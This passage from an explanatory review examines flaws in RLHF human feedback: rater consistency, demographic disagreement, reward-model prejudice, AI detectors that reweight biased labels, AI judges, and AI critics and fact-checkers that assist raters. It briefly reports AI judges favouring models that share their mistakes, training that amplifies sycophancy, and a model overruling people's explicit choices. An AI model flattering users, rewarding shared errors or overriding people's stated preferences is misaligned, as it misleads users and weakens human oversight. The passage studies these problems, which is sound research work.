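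The 18.6% comes from simulated panels. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the score was above 50. Drawing only from the steadier half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less steady half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to add the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering out the less steady raters would then change about one verdict in nine. That is still a lot, but Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts, where small changes in a panel matter most. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report how many verdicts would change if they split the raters at random.

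A high ratio doesn't show that a rater was careless. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a single theme can contain both mild and serious requests. Suppose two raters score five prompts on one theme, and that five random scores from either of them have an average variance of 800:

| Rater | Scores | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 85, 90, 90, 90, 95 | 90 | 10 | 0.01 |
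| Judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 800 | 1 |

The filter would keep the first rater and might remove the second, who read more carefully. It would also raise the average harm score. This could explain at least some of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between raters' ratios and their average scores, even if no rater was careless.

Some raters were probably careless or had no view. One gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to one for a much more graphic version. On four pairs where one prompt seemed clearly worse, 7.9% of the ratings went the wrong way by more than 15 points. That is a different measure from the ratio, but it suggests that the problem affects far fewer than half of all raters.

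Race, gender, age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost nothing about a rater's ratio, so the filter would not obviously remove any one demographic group. But it would remove more of the people who saw less harm in the prompts. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority over the outcome. If raters are there to apply the developer's rules, removing those who depart from them is ordinary quality control. If they provide evidence, the developer needs a reason to think the lenient ones are less accurate. If they have authority because they represent the public, removing them is closer to taking voters off the electoral roll.

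Repeated items are a fairer test of carelessness than the ratio, because a discerning rater has no reason to fail it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They leave open whether using such tests to filter or reweight ratings would produce a better reward model.

### Disagreement and prejudice

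Raters who each answer consistently can still differ from one another because of who they are. Researchers studying toxic language first documented these differences and then looked for ways to preserve them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Gordon and colleagues, whose "jury learning" keeps dissenting views instead of merging them into a majority label. They also cite Davani and colleagues, who found that models that preserve individual raters' perspectives can outperform a majority vote on subjective tasks.

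In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher harm scores. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower scores. These differences were systematic but small: raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. That gap is partly due to the study's design, since the prompts were meant to vary widely. A small difference between groups can still matter if a developer hires raters mostly from one group.

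Harm is partly a question of values, so none of this shows that anyone is wrong. Correcting errors can't settle whose view to follow, so a developer has to decide. Prejudice is different, because the group of the person being judged affects the judgement when it shouldn't. In one question from BBQ, a test of stereotypes, a Christian man and a Muslim man run from an explosion, and the Christian man confesses to planting the bomb. Anyone who answers that the Muslim man probably planted it is wrong, whatever their values. In another version nobody confesses, and the right answer is that we can't tell.

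In-group bias is the same kind of mistake in favour of one's own group, such as asking for stronger evidence before blaming someone of one's own religion. A developer can test for both by swapping the groups and changing nothing else. The test assumes that the group is irrelevant, which is easy to defend when raters are judging a bombing but harder when they are judging a joke, because it can matter who tells it.

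In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave BBQ questions to seven public reward models and took the option each model scored highest as its answer. Two tended to choose the stereotyped answer and two tended to choose "unknown". Another, UltraRM, usually answered correctly, but when it scored sentences about a person in a different test, it preferred stereotyped sentences for every group. A model that uses evidence when it is available can therefore still fall back on stereotypes when it isn't.

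A reward model can be prejudiced even if its raters are not. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models ranked words for gay people and Black people near the bottom, alongside terms for violent crime in one model and broken computer code in another. The researchers suggest that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe answers that raters rejected. If so, raters who rightly rejected hateful text may have taught the model to penalise any mention of the people that text attacked.

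### Whose opinions a reward model matches

For questions with no right answer, Elle compared reward models with opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, which record the views of 60 demographic groups in the United States on 493 questions. A reward model gives each answer option a score, r, and Elle turned the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of an option = e^r / (sum of e^r over all options)

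For each question, the match with a group is then

match = 1 − (distance between the two sets of shares / largest possible distance)

averaged over all questions. A match of 1 means that the reward model's shares are identical to the group's.

How closely a reward model matched people depended mostly on the model. In PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

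This does not necessarily mean that the models favour Southerners' opinions, because the shares depend on the scale of the rewards, which ratings do not determine. If two options score 0.2 apart, the shares are 55% and 45%; if they score 2 apart, the shares are 88% and 12%, though the preferred option is the same. A reward model with small score differences will look closest to groups whose members are evenly divided and far from groups whose members mostly agree. That might be part of why politically extreme groups came last. The scale would matter less in training, where developers can offset a small one by increasing λ.

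Elle also tried to shift the scores by adding a description of a person to the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member of a group, or including a survey question and answer about the person's background. All three had statistically detectable but small effects (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard scale), and most models matched the target group better without them. On stereotypes, the added text made two models worse and one better. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

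### Values that came before the ratings

Some of a reward model's leanings come from the language model it was built from. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found this by comparing two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same ratings. The one built from Google's Gemma scored "love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely, using lists of words that psychologists associate with individual achievement or with relationships. Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked achievement words higher, and those built on Gemma ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the Llama models'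 ten highest-scoring words included about two achievement words, while the Gemma models' included none.

To find the source, the researchers went back to the original language models. They ran the formula for the ideal policy backwards:

implied reward = (1/λ) × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if nobody trained one from the other. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. After the researchers gave less weight to words that neither model would use, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward, and only a formatting mark had a lower one than "Love". "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models of various sizes from the two families.

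The difference was already present before either company trained its model to follow instructions. It also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical ratings, even when they varied the source and amount of data. Unbiased raters would therefore not guarantee an unbiased reward model. Shared tendencies in the original language models might also explain some of the overlap in which groups Elle's seven models match.

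One-word answers are an unusual test, and the studies don't show how much these leanings affect a finished chatbot's longer answers. Ratings probably have more effect on topics that they cover well.

### Raters under strain

A rater's judgments may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. A rater might bring the strain from other work, such as moderating violent content, or develop it while comparing answers about abuse and suicide. Most evidence of this strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from the work of comparing chatbot answers.

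The most direct evidence would come from companies' records of individual raters. If the hypothesis is correct, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with her cumulative exposure to distressing material, even after researchers account for changes in the topics, models and instructions. An experiment could test whether the link is causal by having people compare the same answers under neutral and stressful conditions, but it would need ethical review because it could harm participants.

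Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan an audit of publicly available models that would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, and measure whether answers to distressed users become more validating as training proceeds. A positive result would show that the measures detect a difference in style, but not that tired or distressed raters caused it. GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new comparisons for one of those versions, and companies may also train for warmth on purpose. Even if strain does change raters' preferences, someone would still have to argue that their unstrained judgement is better.

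### Asking better questions

Many remedies for these problems come from survey research and need no AI. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards alongside other accounts of RLHF. They argue that the questions put to raters may not measure what developers think they measure, and they criticize how developers combine and interpret the answers. They also find that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a model reflects. The paper does not test whether better surveys produce better models.

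PRISM has some of the features of a better survey. It includes samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and it asks people to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. But its respondents took a median of 13 minutes to answer about 20 questions, so *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* treats their replies as first thoughts rather than considered views. A representative sample can correct for who answers, but not for respondents who haven't formed an opinion. An "I don't know" option helps more with that problem, and adding one can change a survey's results dramatically.

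Randomising the order of answers is even simpler. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of written and spoken answers, found that ratings varied with the order of the answers, their length and how many items a participant had already rated. If people pick the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, showing each answer first equally often returns the overall split to 50–50 and turns a systematic error into a random one. Randomisation can't do the same for length, because length is part of the answer.

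A developer can also try to change how raters choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of making people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm assumes they follow, using tasks with a series of decisions. Researchers showed participants the quantities in the formula, trained them to apply it, or reworded the question. All three had significant effects, but rewording worked only for some formulas in some settings. Showing the quantities is a proof of concept, because researchers must already know the reward they would normally be trying to learn from the ratings.

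Training raters is more practical, but its benefits may not carry over to new tasks. In a follow-up experiment, people who had learned to apply a formula in one task did not follow it in a new one, possibly because the effort tired them. Such training also does not change what raters know. After perfect training, a rater who wrongly believes that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon will more reliably choose the answer that matches her belief.

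## An AI that marks which human labels to distrust

A developer who can't change how raters choose can still decide how much to believe each choice. Horter and colleagues hand that decision to a language model. It reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The reward model still trains on every label, but a suspicious label gets a lower β:

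β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls there. A label with D well below θ gets a β near 1, the usual value, while a label with D well above θ gets a β near 0 and so has almost no influence on the reward.

Take k = 10 and θ = 0.5, and suppose that three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses a sound one. With β = 1 for everyone, the fitted reward gap is ln(1/3), or about −1.1, where a negative number favours the biased answer. Now suppose the detector assigns D = 0.8 to each of the three biased labels and D = 0.2 to the sound one. Their β values are logistic(−3), about 0.047, and logistic(3), about 0.953. If g is the reward of the sound answer minus that of the biased one, the training penalty becomes

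−3 × ln(logistic(−0.047g)) − ln(logistic(0.953g))

which is lowest at g ≈ +2.6. The single sound label has outvoted the other three. In general, the sound answer gets the higher reward if the β values of its labels add up to more than those of the biased labels. Here a sound label counts about 20 times as much as a biased one, so it could outvote up to 20 of them.

### Why D belongs to the chosen answer

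If the developer instead distrusted every label on a question that tends to mislead people, a statistician's correct answer to the Linda problem would count as little as the wrong answers, though it is the most useful label. A low β shared by all labels on a question also can't reverse the majority, as in the Great Wall example.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a small set of questions. A model trained with a β that depended on the chosen answer was right 54.6% of the time. Accuracy was 50.2% when β depended on both the answer and the question, and 9.4% when it depended only on the question, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%).

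Tying β to the choice also changes what β means. In the ordinary model, the probabilities of a rater's two possible choices add up to 100%. In the example, they add up to 139%, because the formula gives the sound choice 92% using its β and the biased choice 47% using the other β. The formula therefore no longer describes how anyone chooses. β has become a weight that an outsider puts on a label after seeing it. This lets β overturn a consistent majority, and the information needed to do so comes entirely from the detector.

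### Results with simulated raters

The larger of the two datasets, CogBias, has 29,000 questions on 29 cognitive biases. The smaller, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers reduced every question to two options, one sound and one biased. They simulated all the human ratings by marking the biased option as preferred in three out of four comparisons on each question.

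The detector for CogBias was Mistral-7B, a small open model. It predicted which of the two options was more biased, and the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders. They then trained a reward model on the weighted labels, used it to train a policy that answers A or B, and tested the policy on new questions.

| Biased labels for each sound one | Correct with β = 1 | Correct with β set by the detector |
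|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model was right 42.4% of the time before this training. With three biased labels for each sound one, adjusting β raised accuracy by 25 points, while the fixed β reduced it to almost zero. Other fixed values and random values of β did equally badly. Without the adjustment, a policy trained on labels that were 75% biased gave biased answers almost every time. Training amplifies sycophancy in the same way. Another base model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, the adjusted model did about as well as the untrained one.

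The BRU results are much weaker. The adjusted model was right 49.2% of the time, against 9–10% with a fixed β. That is 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions and the gain was not statistically significant. Random guessing between two options would score about the same. Horter and colleagues also tested the BRU-trained model on 100 anchoring questions from CogBias, where it scored 44.3%, against 37.7% for the untrained model. The difference was significant, but both scores were below the 50% expected from guessing.

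### Where the right answers came from

These simulated raters were an unusually easy test of the method, because they fell for the bias at the same rate on every question and the biased option always reflected a bias that psychologists have named. Raters in real projects are probably biased on some questions and reliable on others, and they compare long answers that differ in many ways. Nobody has tested the method on labels from real raters.

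The detector also relied on known answers, because for some biases Mistral tended to mark the sound option as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers for each bias, 580 in all, to find these cases and reverse the scores. That is a large correction from a small number of questions per bias. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't distinguish a set of wants from its exact opposite, and here the known answers made it possible to tell which scores to reverse. The correction also requires knowing which bias each question tests, and chatbot conversations aren't sorted by bias.

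The researchers also used known answers to choose k and θ for CogBias. They tried many pairs of values and kept the pair that worked best on a validation set, k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A better detector may need fewer known answers. On BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased option 98% of the time overall and over 93% of the time for each of the eight biases, with no reversal.

The more common biased labels are, the more accurate a detector has to be. With a k as high as 30, β is close to all or nothing, so a detector that is right with probability p keeps roughly a share p of the sound labels and 1 − p of the biased ones. If there are three biased labels for each sound one, the sound labels it keeps outnumber the biased ones when p > 3(1 − p), or p > 75%. The threshold is 50% when the two kinds are equally common and 83% when there are five biased labels for each sound one. This is a rough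 calculation, since it treats the detector's mistakes as random within each type of bias, but the results fit it well. Adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 points on the 21 biases where the detector was more than 85% accurate, and by at most 1 point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate.

The overall score of 67.6% therefore combines two very different outcomes. The model learned to avoid most of the biases almost completely, but it learned to fall for four of them almost every time. On those four, training probably made the policy worse. Horter and colleagues note that even a useless detector did no harm, which is true compared with a fixed β, but a fixed β had already done nearly all the harm possible.

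They also tested how much error the detector could tolerate by adding random noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. By their measure, the correct weights still helped more than the wrong weights hurt. But they only recalculated the weights and did not retrain the model, and by the calculation above, the sound labels would not outweigh a three-to-one majority at 57% accuracy. Consistent errors would be worse than random noise, because a detector that always misreads one kind of answer would mark sound labels on those answers as biased, and collecting more labels would not help.

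### The detector's ceiling

In the experiment with equal numbers of sound and biased labels, the raters' choices contained no information about which option was right. All of that information came from the detector and its calibration. The resulting policy scored 82.7%, close to the detector's 82.2% accuracy at identifying the biased option. With three biased labels for each sound one, the policy did worse than the detector. In that case, a developer would have been better off discarding the ratings and training on the detector's outputs, though the paper doesn't include this comparison.

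In this experiment, the detector rather than the rater set the limit on what could be learned from the feedback. That is progress if the detector's limit is higher. Horter and colleagues expect it to be, because a strong model can sometimes outperform a weak supervisor, and because recognising a bias may be easier than avoiding it, since language models learn from books and articles on cognitive bias.

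However, AI models are also limited in how well they recognize bias. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) asked six leading models to find passages in 50 news articles that could trigger a cognitive bias in the reader. The models were fairly good at identifying which biases an article played on, but poor at finding the passages. The best model scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while two trained annotators scored 0.50 when compared with each other. The models relied on surface cues. They marked appeals to authority in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the agreed labels, because they tended to include experts whose claims the article supported with evidence. An AI that checked human labels with the same tendency would flag raters' choices as biased when they chose an answer with a good source.

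Fettach and De Bie left out confirmation bias because it depends on what a reader already believes, which no passage contains. The same problem affects D. Two raters may choose the same answer, one because she checked it and the other because it matches what she already believed. A detector given only the question, the answers and the choice has to assign both labels the same β.

### Language models have cognitive biases too

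A detector can also share the bias it is meant to catch. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) adapted classic psychology experiments for language models. In one, a buyer chooses between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. People tend to switch from the first phone to the second when a third is added, rated 60 but priced at $438, even though the third is plainly worse than the second and should not affect the choice. In another, the premises are that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent. People often accept the conclusion that some diamonds are transparent because it is believable, even though it doesn't follow. Models trained to follow instructions, some of them with human feedback, generally showed these biases more strongly than the versions without that training.

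*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a similar result when it compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. In a second study, most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases strongly, while the version before chatbot training had neither. Maier concluded that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect or prevent such biases.

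Omission bias shows what can go wrong with β. Suppose raters prefer inaction three times out of four because of this bias, and the detector shares it. The detector might then assign D = 0.2 to the biased labels and D = 0.8 to the sound one, the reverse of the earlier example. The fitted gap would go from −1.1 to about −4.9. The correction would greatly amplify the raters' bias, and the developer would see the detector agreeing with most raters.

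It is not clear how much of this comes from human feedback. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two models with different biases on each other's instruction data. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. Chatbot training still mattered, strengthening one form of belief bias in one model and reversing it in the other. This doesn't contradict Cheung and colleagues, who studied different biases, but it suggests that better ratings alone would not produce an unbiased detector.

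Newer models are better in some respects. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found answers consistent with a cognitive bias in 17.8–57.3% of situations across 45 models, and larger models were often less biased. Instructions can also reduce bias. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues gave eleven models three numbers that fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The original experiment with people used 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers" learns little from testing 4, 6, 8, because a yes would also fit "increasing numbers". Testing 1, 3, 5 would distinguish the two rules. Models, like people, mostly tested triples that fit their guess. Prompts that psychologists had designed to make people look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

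Other biases have become harder to see. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The largest apparent leanings towards yes or no came mostly from the word itself and its place in the list of options. Several of the newest models would have passed the usual check, because they seemed consistent when the question was flipped, but they still leaned towards one kind of verdict, whichever word stood for it and wherever that word appeared.

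### Replacing the raters

If a model can judge human labels, a developer might use it to do the rating instead of people. One advantage is that a model doesn't get tired. Another is that a developer can measure its biases by asking it the same question a thousand times in different forms, which wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the earlier questions.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven AI judges for bias. They had each judge compare two answers, changed something that shouldn't matter, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the same question. Swapping the order of the answers, which tests for the best-known bias of AI judges, changed 37 extra verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges. It changed at most 6 for the five judges from 2026, which include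 GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The effects of emotional tone and citations had not weakened. On mathematics and science questions, changes of tone and added padding cut GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 94% to 77% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97% to 84%. These figures may overstate the bias, because the better answer in each pair was only clearer than the other, and rewriting it in an angry or cheerful tone could have made it less clear. All five 2026 judges also marked down good answers for padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it.

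Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models converted to return probabilities instead of text. They are far cheaper to run, and they work much as Mistral did when it produced D. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed an extra 6 verdicts in 100 for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but an extra 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it. In most tests, the change reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, changing the tone, or adding a citation to the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts. An extreme value of D can therefore be wrong for a superficial reason.

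Using several AI judges helps less than it seems. The decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.95. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trained models on scores from groups of AI judges, warns that using a group reduces individual quirks but keeps shared biases. Dropping the answers on which judges disagree also has a drawback, since one judge may have detected a safety problem that the others missed.

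A judge may also favour the model it is training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that AI judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% correct against 41%. If a judge and the model it is training come from the same company, the judge will give full reward to the errors they share.

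People and models do make different mistakes, though, which is the best argument for keeping both. Human raters don't share the models' tendency to answer "no", and models don't tire after two hundred comparisons. A detector helps most where its errors are mostly unrelated to the raters' errors. Developers would have to measure how much the errors overlap for each bias, on questions with known answers, before they could trust a low β.

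### Who decides that a preference is a mistake

Reweighting labels means deciding that some people didn't want what they chose. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They say they do this only where many psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that shortcuts help people who are short of time, but a model doesn't work under the same limits, and its users may accept a biased answer with little questioning.

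Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, dispute the assumption behind this reply. Most researchers agree that models should have fewer social stereotypes, but they have said little about which cognitive biases models should lose. A shortcut that misleads in one situation may work well in another, so someone has to decide which outcomes count as good. Removing a bias also doesn't make a model neutral. A self-driving car without omission bias would take a moral position by swerving to hit one pedestrian instead of three.

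The reply is convincing for the Linda problem. Nobody who understands the argument about bank tellers wants to keep the wrong answer, so correcting it serves the rater's aim of being right. The reply is less convincing for many of the biases in CogBias, which include loss aversion and a preference for the status quo. There, the "correct" option was the one that the dataset's scoring rule rated least biased, but a person who minds losing $100 more than she enjoys gaining it has made no error of fact.

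Some biases appear only when choices are compared. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. That may be ordinary caution, but psychologists see a bias because the same people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they are inconsistent, because the second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. D applies to one label at a time, so using it to flag the cautious choice amounts to deciding that the person should take more risks, when she could be just as consistent by being cautious both times.

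Horter and colleagues define their target as the preference a person would express without the bias. One way to find it would be to show raters both of their choices and ask whether they want to change either. The method reweights the labels without asking raters, so it can't distinguish those who would change a choice from those who would stand by it.

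## An AI that finds evidence for fact-checkers

Reweighting labels corrects for raters' mistakes after they have chosen. Developers can also help raters before they choose, by giving them an AI assistant that points out flaws in an answer or looks up facts. This makes sense if raters make mistakes because they missed something or didn't know it. But raters may over-rely on the assistant and make errors they would not have made alone.

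### Critics that point out flaws

OpenAI first tried the idea on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list the flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some raters also saw eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt or edit. These raters found about 50% more flaws than raters without help. They also rated the model's own summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

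To check whether ratings fell only because the critiques made raters too harsh, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The model sometimes correctly classified a summary as flawed but didn't produce a critique that explained why, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

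In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Most of the training examples contained a bug that a contractor had hidden and described, so raters could check whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught many more hidden bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote more complete reviews than those working alone.

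But these reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They did contain fewer false alarms, because contractors deleted some of CriticGPT's comments about bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT's comments were already in the review when a contractor opened it, and contractors mostly kept or deleted them. They less often added their own, which helps explain why the reviews were no more complete.

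CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the labels and add consistent new ones, but they did not test this by training a model on the assisted ratings.

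OpenAI lets its later AI code reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The researchers call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

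### Dividing the work by confidence

A team at Google DeepMind looked for a way to combine people and AI that would outperform either alone. The team chose fact-checking as its test because people already find the task hard and its answers are more objective than judgements of quality, as Bridgers (2024) explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight*. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

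The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as correct.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
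2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

An automatic check rejected any output whose quotations did not match the search results word for word.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and kept the outputs that passed the check, about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and

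confidence = outputs with the most common verdict / all outputs that passed

If the checker rates a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 outputs, the confidence is 0.61. This number measures how consistent the checker is, which here correlated fairly well with whether it was right. The researchers used the AI's verdict when the confidence was above 0.62 and the raters' verdict otherwise. This left 280 sentences, about 15%, to the raters.

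The raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. They could search the web, but most had no special training in fact-checking.

| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with the majority of raters on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
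| The same, with raters who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority of raters, which is still below the AI.)

The combination beat the AI because raters did better on the sentences they received. There the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. The overall gain is

share of sentences sent to people × (raters' accuracy − AI's accuracy on those sentences)

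which is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. The same arithmetic shows how much this division could achieve. If raters had judged all 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%, because the remaining errors were in sentences where the AI was confident and wrong.

### Ten ways to show the same research

On the 280 sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it was meant to assist, so it could easily have made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues divided a new round of raters into ten separate groups of about 72. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence. The last group saw two complete reports arguing for opposite verdicts. The instructions for every assisted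 group included a warning that the AI could be wrong.

Only the group that saw just search results and quotations did significantly better than the raters who worked alone. The table compares these two groups with a group that also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | On all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
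| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they led raters into many errors they would have avoided alone. Quotations let raters judge the evidence and reach their own conclusions. They may also have been useful when the AI's verdict was wrong, since the AI can find good evidence and misread it.

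Whether it pays to show verdicts therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the share of sentences on which it is right, the figures in the table give

change in accuracy = 14.7a − 16.5(1 − a) percentage points

On the 280 sentences, where a = 0.605, the gain is only about 2.4 points. It disappears at a = 0.53. At a = 0.9 it would be 11.6 points, if raters reacted the same way to easier sentences. Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure removes most of the cases where they could safely have followed it. A developer who tested assistants on all the sentences might therefore choose the wrong one for the sentences people actually rate.

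Raters who saw search results without selected quotations scored 68.7%, hardly better than raters without help, so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have been useful. A verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance, but adding a confidence score did, even though the score was always low on these sentences. Raters who saw the two opposing reports did not over-rely on them, but they did not benefit either, and their accuracy was 64.9%. The checker had not learned to argue for both sides, and raters may have ignored the reports because they were so long.

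In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. Evidence also took time to read, and every form of help made raters slower.

The advantage of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. A difference as large as that between 73.3% and 67.3% would arise by chance about 2.3% of the time. With nine kinds of help, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck could be as high as 21%. Quotations also did not significantly outperform most of the other kinds of help.

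Earlier experiments make luck a less likely explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowd workers check claims using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanations. The workers relied too much on explanations that were wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding sources to a model's answers made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones.

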